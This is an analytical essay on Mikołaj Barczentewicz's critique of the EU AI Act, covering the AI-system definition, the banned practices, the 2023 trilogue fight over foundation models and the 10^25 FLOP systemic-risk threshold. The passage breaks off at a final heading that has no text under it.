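# Mikołaj Barczentewicz on the EU AI Act's Rules for Foundation and General-Purpose AI Models

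## 2021–2022: The proposed AI Act and Barczentewicz's objection to its scope

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Commission's draft regulated AI according to its use. The final law also regulates the large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on which other companies build their products. Mikołaj Barczentewicz, a legal scholar at the University of Surrey in England, has criticised the Act since 2021. His first objection was that it would in practice govern nearly all software, not just AI.

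### Barczentewicz and the organisations that published him

Barczentewicz earned his first law degree in Warsaw and completed a doctorate on constitutional change at Oxford in 2020, according to the biography on his website. He has also worked as a programmer, which may explain his habit of testing legal definitions against specific software. He is an associate professor at the University of Surrey and research director of its Law and Technology Hub. He is also a senior scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), whose biography says he practised law in Warsaw, in fields including EU and competition law. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, discloses that he has consulted for companies with an interest in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms.

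ICLE is a research centre in the law-and-economics tradition, which judges legal rules largely by their costs and the incentives they create. Individuals, foundations and businesses fund it, and it does not disclose its donors, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. *Google Academics Inc*, a campaign report on Google's payments to scholars, lists a study by ICLE's Geoffrey Manne among work by academics Google funded. The study concerned antitrust and is not evidence of who funded Barczentewicz's work on AI.

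The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with staff in Washington and Brussels, published Barczentewicz's 2021 report. The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a nonprofit that describes itself as nonpartisan. The report names no donors to either organization. The Center says it promotes policies that "maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation", so it was an advocate in the debate over the Act. Readers can still check most of Barczentewicz's objection against the draft law.

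### How the Commission's draft worked

The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few practices: manipulating people with subliminal techniques, exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. The next category, high-risk systems, covered safety parts of products that EU law already regulated, such as machinery, and systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants or checking travel documents at a border. For chatbots and deepfakes, the draft required little more than telling people what they were dealing with, and it imposed no duties on most other AI.

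The proposal put the heaviest duties on the provider, the person or company that develops a system and places it on the EU market or puts it into use under its own name. Whether those duties applied depended on the system's intended purpose. An image-recognition program for sorting holiday photographs would not be subject to them, but much the same program would be high-risk if a company sold it to border guards. A company that made a general model with no particular purpose did not clearly fit this scheme.

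After the Commission proposes an EU law, the European Parliament and the Council amend the proposal and must agree on a single text. Voters elect the members of Parliament, while the Council consists of ministers from the national governments, under a presidency that rotates every six months. Once each body has a position, their negotiators usually settle the differences in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings that the Commission also attends. *The EU AI Act* (2022), an explainer from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, predicted a vote in Parliament that November, trilogues from December and a finished law in the first half of 2023. Parliament settled its position only in June 2023, so the definition of AI remained open to debate for more than two years.

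### The definition of an AI system

In *More Than Meets The AI*, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) focused their criticism on Article 3(1), the definition of an "AI system", because it determines what the rest of the law can cover. (Benjamin Mueller was then a policy analyst at the Center.) Under the April 2021 text, software was an AI system if its developers had used at least one technique listed in Annex I and it could produce outputs in pursuit of objectives set by humans, such as predictions, recommendations, content or decisions that affect its surroundings.

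Annex I grouped the techniques under three letters:

- (a) machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, including deep learning;
- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including knowledge bases, inference engines and expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written down;
- (c) statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

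They argued that the test about outputs is "almost meaningless" because it excludes only software that no human designed or that produces nothing. The definition's scope therefore depends on its list of techniques, which is also broad. Clause (c) covers even basic linear regression, which fits a straight line to data and is not usually called artificial intelligence. They also questioned whether any software falls outside clause (b), which covers approaches based on logic or knowledge. The Commission had intended this breadth. It wanted the definition to be "as technology neutral and futureproof as possible" so that the law would also cover new methods.

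They are clearly right about clause (c). Their reading of clause (b) relies on the everyday sense of "logic" and "knowledge", whereas computer scientists use these terms for a narrower family of programs. A court might well have adopted the narrower sense, but the draft did not distinguish between the two, and a cautious company had to plan for the wide reading. Clifford Chance's *Impact of the new EU AI regulation on financial sector firms* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, also concluded that firms might have to assume that the definition could cover a very wide range of software.

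In the simplest of the report's five examples, a school writes an Excel macro, a short script inside a spreadsheet, that checks an applicant's postcode against a list to see whether the applicant lives in the school's catchment area. Because the macro applies a stored rule to stored facts, Barczentewicz and Mueller class it as a logic-based expert system under clause (b). It also generates an output, yes or no, for an objective that the school has set, so it is an AI system. It is high-risk because Annex III lists systems for "determining access" to educational institutions, and the macro helps to do this. The school is the provider because it wrote the macro and uses it.

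The school would therefore have to fulfil the whole set of duties, including a risk management system for the macro's entire life, testing against thresholds, detailed technical documentation, automatic logs, a way for humans to override the result, and a quality management system. Before using the macro, the school would also have to show through a conformity assessment that it met the requirements. None of these duties would apply if a clerk compared the same postcodes by eye.

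The report's second example, a small firm's recruitment website that warns applicants who lack a required professional licence, is about as convincing as the first, because Annex III listed recruitment and selection. The remaining three are weaker: a bank's search tool for its call-centre staff, a chatbot that guides citizens around a government website, and a city's system for road pricing and traffic lights. Barczentewicz and Mueller quote the draft's wording for the school and the recruitment site, but they treat the other three as high-risk only because of their sectors. Annex III was narrower, listing creditworthiness assessments in finance, decisions about eligibility for benefits in public services, and safety components in road traffic. A tool that finds a caller's file does not assess creditworthiness. The traffic lights might count as a safety component, but the road pricing would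 not.

### What the breadth would cost

The report's cost figures all come from the Center's own work, chiefly a paper that Mueller published in July 2021. The best known is a cost to the European economy of €30 billion over five years. The Commission and several academics objected that this estimate applied the cost of high-risk compliance too widely, since only 10 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk. Barczentewicz and Mueller answered that nobody had supplied evidence for the 10 per cent. Their reply is fair, since the Commission's own supporting study contains only an assumption that high-risk systems made up 10 per cent of AI investment, with the caveat that "the actual proportion is unknown" and would depend on the definition. But the same uncertainty undermines the €30 billion estimate, because any total for the whole economy needs some figure for the high-risk share.

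The report also puts the cost of building a quality management system at up to €400,000 for a company that has none. Critics replied that many companies already have one. Barczentewicz and Mueller thought this missed the point, because the promise of AI lies in companies that do not exist yet. They expected the loss from products never built to far exceed the direct costs, but did not estimate it. The Commission's study offers them some support, since some of the companies and others interviewed for it said they might avoid making regulated systems altogether.

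Their last figure is that the high-risk category would affect about one-third of the European economy. This figure is based on sectors, so it is a poor guide to how much software would be subject to duties. For example, a bank's branch locator falls within that third but would not be high-risk on any sensible reading of Annex III.

### Does a broad definition matter if few uses carry duties?

An obvious reply to this whole argument is that meeting the definition in Article 3(1) places few demands on a company unless its system also falls under a ban, the high-risk list or the transparency rules. Clifford Chance told its clients to look to those provisions to learn what the law would require of them. On this view, it hardly matters that a word processor might technically be an AI system.

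The reply refutes the claim that the Act would regulate all software, at least if "regulate" means imposing serious duties. But it doesn't resolve the problem of the school's macro, because within the high-risk areas only the definition distinguished a neural network from a spreadsheet formula, and the draft definition did this poorly.

Barczentewicz and Mueller also argued that the Act could affect software outside those areas. The Act is a harmonising regulation, which means that it replaces national rules on the matters it covers. The University of Aberdeen's response to the draft likewise described its logic as replacing divergent national rules with uniform ones. If the Act covers nearly all software, it may displace national laws on nearly all software, including software on which it imposes no duties. Barczentewicz and Mueller added that the Commission could later widen the risk categories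 by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so a prudent company would have to study the law whatever category its software is in now. This second point is weaker, because many laws allow for later extension and reading a statute costs far less than complying with it.

Supporters of a broad definition could have given a better answer by accepting that the definition covered the macro and defending that result. If the postcode table has an error, a child loses a school place, and the harm is the same whether or not the software learned anything. The policy researchers Renda and Engler praised a broad definition partly because it left no AI technique outside the law. AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, warned that a narrower definition would turn the Act into a "paper tiger". The ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, found in *A serious loophole in Europe's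 draft AI Regulation?* (2021) that even the draft's scope was too narrow to protect people's rights.

So the dispute over Article 3(1) was partly about the law's purpose. If the purpose is to control automated decisions about people, the law should cover simple software. Barczentewicz and Mueller thought a law on AI should deal with dangers that AI in particular creates and that existing law misses. They wrote that if unfair hiring is the worry, lawmakers should supervise hiring, whether or not the employer uses AI.

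They offered two ways to narrow the definition. The first was to delete clauses (b) and (c) and limit clause (a) to "uninterpretable machine learning systems", meaning those whose outputs humans cannot understand or trace. This would exclude the macro and reward research into models that people can inspect. They admitted that it would penalise systems that are accurate but opaque. They did not discuss that it would also exclude unfair scoring formulas that are transparent.

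Their other option was to define AI by what a system can do, for example as a computerised system that makes its own decisions affecting "the physical welfare of its users". That wording suits a self-driving car much better than the rest of Annex III. Taken literally, it would leave out most software for credit scoring and recruitment, two of the uses the Commission most wanted to cover.

### The 2022 brief and the prohibited practices

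By then the Council had begun to move closer to Barczentewicz's position. In November 2021 its presidency circulated a compromise text with a modified definition, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute read as narrowing the scope to machine learning. In February, Barczentewicz (2022) acknowledged in *EU's Compromise AI Legislation Remains Fundamentally Flawed* that the governments seemed to have noticed the problem and were trying to fix it, but he was not satisfied. On 1 March ICLE published his issue brief on Articles 3 and 5, which examined both the original draft and the compromise.

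The brief added a rule-of-law argument to the earlier one about cost. According to ICLE's summary, *ICLE Brief Examines the EU's Overly Broad Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), he objected that the definitions differed widely from how officials had presented the law to the public and to legislators. He wanted a definition "much more aligned with people's intuitive understanding" of AI, so that the Act would not surprise the businesses and citizens it bound. This argument is stronger than the earlier one because it does not depend on any estimate in euros.

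The Council went further in its position of December 2022. It deleted Annex I and limited the definition to systems using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. This removed statistical methods but kept the category that had covered the school's macro. Barczentewicz still found the Act's final wording too broad in 2024.

Article 5, the list of banned practices, raised the same difficulty more sharply, because a company can't make a banned practice lawful by meeting extra requirements, as it can with a high-risk use. The draft prohibited AI that uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. In the 2021 report, Barczentewicz and Mueller pointed out that EU law defined none of these phrases, and asked whether all advertising aims to distort behaviour. They feared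 that judges might extend the ban to recommendation feeds, games and user interface design. The harm requirement makes that less likely than they suggested, since most advertisements injure nobody, but "psychological harm" is vague enough to give the worry some basis. In the brief, Barczentewicz wrote more bluntly that "the drafters may be conflating science and science fiction".

He also criticized the ban on social scoring as poorly drafted and inadequately justified. He thought the wording could outlaw the risk scoring that lenders and insurers do every day. The original draft posed little risk to them, because it banned scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. His concern is more plausible under the Council's compromise, which extended the ban to private actors. Even then, the ban applied only where a score led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment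 in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A lender could still consider repayment history under that test, but might break the law by raising interest rates because of social media posts, a practice many people would want the law to cover. Genicot (2025), in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, observed that the final Act does not intend to prohibit ordinary creditworthiness scoring by lenders.

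In the 2021 report, Barczentewicz and Mueller did not discuss general-purpose models as a subject for regulation. They mentioned GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, only as an example of software that generates text. ICLE's summary of the 2022 brief covers the definition and the prohibited practices but does not mention general-purpose models either. The European Parliament added rules for these models to its text in June 2023, according to its publication *Artificial intelligence act*.

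## 2023: The negotiations over foundation models

The Commission's draft had no clear place for general-purpose models, and this became urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The EU had to decide whether to put duties on the developers of such models regardless of how their customers used them. The dispute nearly stopped the law from passing. Barczentewicz addressed Parliament's plans in June 2023, in a filing to an American agency that he wrote with five others, but there is no known comment by him on the negotiations that followed.

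### The Council's first answer

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The position covered "general purpose AI systems", meaning systems that perform widely applicable functions, such as recognising speech or translating text, and can serve many purposes. If customers might put such a system to a high-risk use, its provider would have to meet requirements close to those for high-risk systems. The Commission would first adapt those requirements in a separate legal act, so their exact content was still unknown.

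The Council still tied duties to uses, so providers could avoid those duties simply by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights foundation, explained at Lambda Days (2023), a programming conference, that the exclusion held until the provider learned that customers were ignoring it. The provider then had to reduce the risks, perhaps by cutting off access. A firm that built a recruitment tool on the model despite the exclusion would have had to meet the high-risk requirements without the provider's help.

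### Parliament's Article 28b

Parliament chose to regulate the models themselves. Two of its committees agreed a text in May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by a large majority, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) reported. It introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that a developer trains on broad data at scale, designs for general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Under a new Article 28b, the developer of such a model would have to do the following before putting it on the market:

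- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts, and document the risks that remained;
- check its training data for suitability and possible bias;
- test the model for performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity;
- limit the energy and other resources that the model consumed;
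- write technical documentation and instructions for the companies that would build on it;
- set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models also had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

The first duty was the hardest to define precisely. Developers can measure how often a model gives dangerous chemical advice, but they have no accepted test for the danger it poses to the rule of law. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) at Harvard noted the concern that so many goals would turn the Act into a catch-all law and leave developers to work out the concrete safeguards. It also described an open letter in which more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Airbus and Renault, warned that the Act could damage Europe's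 competitiveness.

### The filing that Barczentewicz co-wrote

ICLE sent its filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, on 12 June, two days before Parliament's vote. The NTIA had asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. In *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Stout, Albrecht and colleagues (2023) used the AI Act as a warning to American officials. They cited Barczentewicz's 2022 article for the claim that the Act covered ordinary general-purpose software. The six authors did not state who wrote which passage, so the arguments about models belong to all of them jointly.

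Their central claim about models is that regulators should look at the product instead. If a product malfunctions, customers care about the malfunction and who is responsible for it. They care no more about whether the software uses ChatGPT or another method to predict text than about whether it was written in C++ or Java. ICLE suggested that the NTIA study strict liability or product liability for AI, which would give injured customers a claim without a new system of advance controls. This fits Barczentewicz's preference for laws against specific harms, which he set out more fully in 2024.

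The comparison with programming languages holds for the customer but not for the company that makes the product. Unlike Java, a language model may invent facts or rank job applicants lower because of their names, and the company that builds on it may have no way to find out why.

The six authors also objected to requiring firms to disclose their training sources. They accepted such rules for public tools that generate images and video, where copyright infringement is likely, but warned that a firm using its own internal data might have to reveal trade secrets. The distinction is fair, and Article 28b partly addressed their concern because it called for a summary of sources rather than a full list.

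They went further and argued that a strict transparency requirement could make advanced machine learning illegal, because nobody can fully explain its outputs. This is a poor description of Parliament's text, which required documentation and an "appropriate" level of interpretability, not an explanation of every answer. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Barczentewicz and Mueller's 2021 proposal to confine the Act to machine learning systems that humans cannot interpret, since those systems are the least able to meet its transparency requirements.

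The weakest passage concerns open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify. ICLE claimed that the amendments would "essentially ban" the open-source community from providing access to generative models, and would stop companies such as OpenAI and Google from offering access through an API, the interface by which one program uses another. Its only source was a post on a technology blog. In a footnote, ICLE hedged a related claim that the EU might fine American companies for giving access to models in the United States, but it did not hedge its claim about the ban.

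In *The truth about the EU AI Act and foundation models*, Bjarnason found that the same amendments left the rules for hosting services unchanged and put the registration duty on a model's developers, not on those who deploy it. A recital in Parliament's text described how developers offering a model through an API should cooperate with their customers, which would make little sense under a ban. The real, narrower difficulty was that Parliament exempted most open-source components from the Act but not foundation models, so a small group of volunteers who released one would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

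ICLE's argument about competition was much better. Suppose a rule costs every company $1 million a year. A large company can spread the cost over many sales, while a new competitor may not be able to pay it at all. The large company may even profit from the rule. If the rule adds $2 to its competitors' cost per unit, the large company can raise its price by up to $2, and it gains if its price rises by more than its own cost per unit. ICLE directed this argument at proposals for a central AI regulator in the United States, but it applies equally to Article 28b. In July, Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, argued in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* that imposing full duties on every developer, large or small, might impede innovation and entrench the companies already in the lead. Bruegel still favoured regulating models, but with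 heavier duties only for "systemic" ones, and it named computing power as one possible way to identify them.

### Should the law regulate models or products?

The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* described one camp that wanted rules only for the products that reach the market and another that wanted rules for the whole production chain. The second camp compared a foundation model to a wholesale component in telecommunications, which other companies buy and resell in their own services.

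The main case for model-level obligations is that companies building on a model cannot assess or repair faults they cannot see. For example, a firm that uses a large language model to sort job applications is the provider of a high-risk system under the Act, so it has to account for the quality of the data and test for bias. But it reaches the model through an API and has never seen the training data. It can test the model on sample applications and reword its instructions, but if the model learned in training to favour one group of applicants, only the developer can retrain it. A thousand firms using the model this way would each have to look for the same fault.

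This argument had wide support in 2023. The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, pointed to a brief, signed by more than 60 experts, that called for rules on foundation models. In *The Economic Case for Foundation Model Regulation*, Leicht (2023) argued that a strong regulatory focus on these models would benefit Europe's economy. Most European companies use AI models rather than train them, so when a few developers check their models thoroughly, thousands of users have less to do.

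Opponents could reply that companies should settle this by contract. If the law holds the recruitment firm liable for its product, the firm will demand information and guarantees from its supplier and buy elsewhere if it gets none. That works where buyers have bargaining power, but a small firm dealing with OpenAI in 2023 mostly had to accept the standard terms.

A better objection is that a developer cannot know what its customers will do. ICLE quoted the NTIA's own remark that a customer may use a tool in ways its developer "did not foresee or intend". A group of academics made a similar point in Verfassungsblog's *Europe and the Global Race to Regulate AI* (2023). They doubted that lawmakers could anticipate the future of a general-purpose technology, and preferred liability after harm occurs to risk assessment in advance.

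Together, these arguments suggest that the developer should be required to pass on what it knows about how it trained the model, and that the customer should be responsible for the risks of each use, because the customer chooses the use and knows what the product is for. This reasoning supports the documentation duties in Article 28b, but it gives much less support to the article's requirement that every developer reduce risks to democracy and the environment.

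Duties to prevent harm need a different justification, most plausibly the risk of misuse that involves no intermediate company. If someone uses a model directly to help make a weapon, there is no recruitment firm or hospital for the law to supervise. The ICLE filing's answer was to punish the criminal, as with any other tool. This is reasonable for fraud, since a court can order compensation, but inadequate where a single misuse could kill many people, because neither the criminal nor the developer could pay for the damage. The filing rejected fears of superintelligence as a basis for new rules and called existing models "essentially just advanced prediction engines", but it conceded that progress in AI might require revisiting this view.

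### Spain's tiers and the November revolt

Spain, which held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2023, sought a compromise between the Council's position and Parliament's. In October it proposed tiered rules under which all foundation models would have transparency duties, and "very capable" ones would also need outside testing and a system for reducing risks. A third set of rules would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users in the EU. Parliament's negotiators broadly accepted the idea.

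The tiers partly answered the competition argument, since the largest companies would bear the largest costs, but this gave those companies less reason to like them. Project DISCO, a blog run by a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objected that the Act was a product safety law. On this view, a product is either safe enough to sell or it is not, and neither its cost nor its number of users should change the rules. Safety law is usually less simple than this. A fault can do more harm when more people are exposed to it, so regulators may reasonably examine a widely used component more closely.

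In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed the tiers. At a technical meeting, representatives of the larger countries asked to withdraw the proposal, and Parliament's officials walked out. The three governments then circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's capabilities, limits and results on tests for bias and safety. The EU would impose no penalties at first but could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the codes. The governments argued that the risks came from the applications of AI, not the technology.

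Two young companies were prominent in this dispute. Mistral AI, which former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded in Paris that spring, released open models and argued publicly that the Act should regulate products. One of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, was Germany's best-known developer of language models and had just announced more than $500 million in funding. The French and German governments both hoped for European rivals to the American companies, and both had heard from these firms. It is hard to establish how far the lobbying changed the governments' position, because they already wanted national champions and may have needed little persuading.

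The governments' main argument resembles the one in the ICLE filing, but there is no evidence that they took it from the filing. The two positions also overlapped in practice. The six authors wrote that if regulators insisted on visibility into AI, they should focus on how developers build their models and on what goes into them. A model card is one way to do that. But the authors doubted that even this would achieve much, whereas the three governments wanted to make model cards compulsory.

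### The December compromise

The final trilogue began on 6 December. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The EU’s AI Act* (2023), the stalemate over foundation models had raised doubts about whether the law could pass before the European elections of June 2024. After three days of talks, the negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December or, by the law firm's account, early on the 9th.

Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, traced much of the result's substance to Parliament and much of its structure to the Council. The negotiators also borrowed elements from the EU's recent laws on online platforms and added a new category to the Act, systemic risk, for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The term "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model" replaced "foundation model".

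The deal set these duties for providers of all GPAI models:

- prepare technical documentation for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightsholders who opt out of data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

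Providers of models with systemic risk also had to:

- evaluate the model, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission;
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity;
- report on its energy efficiency, which the final text moved into the documentation for all GPAI models.

Bird & Bird, a law firm, summarised the deal in much the same two groups. Open-source models received a lighter version of the first group, unless they posed systemic risk. The rule on training data also improved. Parliament had wanted a summary of the *copyrighted* material, but a developer that copies billions of web pages can hardly check the copyright status of each. The final version requires a summary of training content in general, following a template from the AI Office, the Commission's new body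 for supervising models. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* called this a clear improvement.

Parliament got binding duties for developers, which the EU could enforce with fines. But the heavier parts of Article 28b, including the quality management system and the general duty to reduce risks, were dropped for most models. The remaining duties for those models were close to a legally required model card, plus the copyright rules. The three governments, which preferred codes, also got part of what they wanted, because providers could rely on codes of practice to show compliance until the EU had formal technical standards. France continued to resist the deal until early February 2024.

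### Where the compute threshold came from

The negotiators chose the amount of computation used to train a model as the test for systemic risk. The law presumes that a GPAI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI had already required American developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to public estimates at the time, only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini exceeded the EU's threshold.

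A common approximation gives the training compute of a language model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

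For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same text, it is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The smaller model would also cross it if trained on more text, at about 24 trillion tokens.

The obvious objection is that compute is a poor proxy for risk, because it measures how much went into training a model rather than what the model can do. Better data or training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. As methods improve, models below a fixed compute threshold can therefore do more. The threshold may miss a small model that is good at a dangerous task and cover a large one that is harmless.

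The practical defence of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, and the result is hard to dispute. A test of capabilities requires a finished model and agreement on what to test, which did not exist in 2023. These advantages justify using compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but not as the final measure of danger. The compromise partly reflected this by allowing a provider to argue that its model did not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and allowing the Commission to designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of business users.

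Hacker (2023), by contrast, thought the threshold was too high. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker, a German law professor, welcomed the deal as a sign that the EU could still regulate technology, but criticised its treatment of foundation models. With the threshold at 10^25, a capable model such as the one with 70 billion parameters would carry only the basic duties, and its developer would not have to test it for dangerous behaviour. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered the model, but would also have extended the heavier duties to more small developers, which the tiers were supposed to spare.

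## 2024: Barczentewicz's verdict on the final text

Diplomats from the member states approved the Act's final wording on 2 February 2024. CCIA Europe (2024), the European arm of the trade association behind Project DISCO, complained the same day that many of the new rules remained unclear. Ten days later, in *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I*, Barczentewicz and Stout (2024) examined one unclear rule in detail, the definition of an AI system. Kristian Stout, ICLE's director of innovation policy, had also co-written the 2023 filing. They promised a series on the Act, but no second part is known. The post mentions general-purpose models only to say that their rules were expected to start in the summer of 2025.

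### What counts as an AI system

The final Article 3(1) has no list of techniques. It borrows instead from the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as *The EU AI Act: two steps forward, one step back* (2024) noted. An AI system is one that:

- runs on a machine;
- operates with "varying levels of autonomy";
- may adapt after deployment;
- has explicit or implicit objectives;
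- infers from its input how to produce an output, for example a prediction or a decision, that can affect its physical or digital surroundings.

Barczentewicz and Stout thought this definition was still very broad. "Varying levels" of autonomy can include very low ones, and on a loose reading almost any program "infers" its output from its input. The rest of the definition supports their view, because all software runs on a machine, adaptation is optional, and any program with a purpose has at least an implicit objective. Only the word "infers" can separate AI from other software, and the article does not explain that word.

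The Act's recitals offer some help, because courts use them to interpret its articles, though a recital cannot override an article. The relevant one is Recital 12 in the final Act, which was Recital 6 in the version that Barczentewicz and Stout read. It treats the ability to infer as the trait that all AI systems share, as NYSBA's *The Impact of the EU AI Act* observed. It also requires more than basic data processing and excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The school's postcode macro from the 2021 report should therefore fall outside the law, because a person wrote its only rule.

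Barczentewicz and Stout doubted that the exclusion would be reliable. Many programmers use tools such as GitHub Copilot to write code, so someone might argue that humans did not "solely" define the rules in the finished program. If a school secretary asks Copilot for the macro and pastes in the result, it may match a handwritten macro character for character, yet only the handwritten one clearly qualifies for the exclusion. But losing the exclusion would not make the macro an AI system, because an AI system has to infer something, and comparing a postcode with a list is very basic data processing.

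Barczentewicz and Stout's objection to the word "infer" itself is harder to answer. The recital links inference to "learning, reasoning or modelling", and they pointed out that older meanings of these words fit a good deal of ordinary software. Their best example is expert systems, which have been in use since 1965. A medical expert system might have the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis", and a component called the inference engine chains such rules together to reach a conclusion.

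Since people wrote every rule, the exclusion seems to apply. But the same recital lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that enable inference, and these traditionally include expert systems. This passage helps Barczentewicz and Stout's case, though they did not mention it. A hospital with such a program would need legal advice to know whether it was an AI system.

Decision trees, which date from the 1960s, are a less troubling example. A tree is a series of questions, so a lender's tree might ask whether an applicant earns more than €30,000 and then whether existing debts exceed €5,000 before approving or refusing the loan. If a loan officer chose those figures, the tree falls under the exclusion. If an algorithm derived them from past loans, the tree is a product of machine learning and probably an AI system, even if the two trees are identical. Barczentewicz and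 Stout added that programmers combine many trees into "random forests", which learn from data and are closer to what people now call AI. They saw a similar blurring in search algorithms that use complex rules of thumb.

They feared that the Act would cover such software inadvertently. For trees that learn from data, the coverage looks deliberate, and with reason. The loan officer can explain the €30,000 limit, but the algorithm's figure may reproduce an old bias in the loan records that nobody has noticed.

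The post suggested limiting the Act to specific techniques that people now broadly consider AI, and called even "machine learning" too wide a category. A short list would give companies more certainty, but it would go out of date, and a company could avoid the law by using a technique not on it. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the definition, and Barczentewicz and Stout hoped these would be specific enough to reassure developers of traditional software.

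### The case for laws against specific harms

The examples led Barczentewicz and Stout to a wider argument against the EU's approach:

1. Developers have used many of these techniques for decades "without cause for concern".
2. A law aimed at techniques will cover too much or too little, because it is in effect "attempting to regulate the use of math".
3. The risks come from how people use computer systems, whether or not those systems are AI.
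4. Laws against specific harms, such as copyright law, deal with such risks and have a long record of doing so.
5. The EU must therefore show that existing laws are insufficient, and they doubted that it had.

The first step is too favorable to old software. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used averages of annual income to unlawfully demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. No sensible definition of AI would cover taking an average, so the case supports the third step, that the technique matters less than the use. But it also reveals a weakness in the fourth, because existing law already prohibited the practice and the scheme still ran for years before a court case ended it.

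The second step describes the Act poorly. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, called the original framework for AI systems technologically neutral and context-specific. A recruitment tool carries heavy duties because it sorts job applicants. Its technique matters only in deciding whether it counts as AI. There, covering too little is at least as real a danger as covering too much, since an employer could use an unfair scoring formula that a manager wrote by hand and stay outside the Act.

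It is reasonable to ask lawmakers to show why existing law is not enough, but Barczentewicz and Stout examined none of the EU's reasons. The Commission had argued in 2021 that opaque and complex systems make it hard to check whether anyone has broken the existing rules. In January 2024, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues identified possible gaps in how EU rules on liability, privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity apply to generative AI, in *Generative AI in EU Law*. These gaps do not prove that Europe needed a general AI law, since lawmakers could have filled them one at a time, but they make it hard to presume that existing law was adequate.

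### Does the argument apply to general-purpose models?

Barczentewicz and Stout did not apply their argument to models, and much of it does not transfer. According to the definition quoted in Mondaq's *A Comprehensive Overview of the EU's AI Act*, a GPAI model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Whether a model qualifies depends on what it can do, whatever technique it uses. A decision tree that approves loans cannot also translate a contract and write a poem, so there is little risk that the model rules will cover ordinary software. They may cover too little, however, because a model that only designs proteins might help someone make a toxin but would probably not be general enough to count.

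The objection to regulating techniques applies more to the compute threshold. CERRE described the Act's use of a single number to classify models as a significant shift away from technological neutrality. Kuśmierz wrote in a 2026 article that the Act instead assesses models with systemic risk on their capabilities and level of advancement. Both descriptions are partly right, because exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption. ITM (2025), a German institute for technology law, explained that the Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. The Commission can therefore correct the figure as training methods improve.

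That flexibility makes the law less predictable. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argued that the Act builds uncertainty about general-purpose models into the law rather than resolving it, because it makes "systemic risk" a flexible and uncertain legal category. Barczentewicz demanded in 2022 that businesses and citizens be able to tell what the Act covers. That demand is a better basis for criticising the model rules than the complaint about regulating mathematics, though he did not use it that way in either of his 2024 texts.

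### Can existing law deal with harms that are hard to trace?

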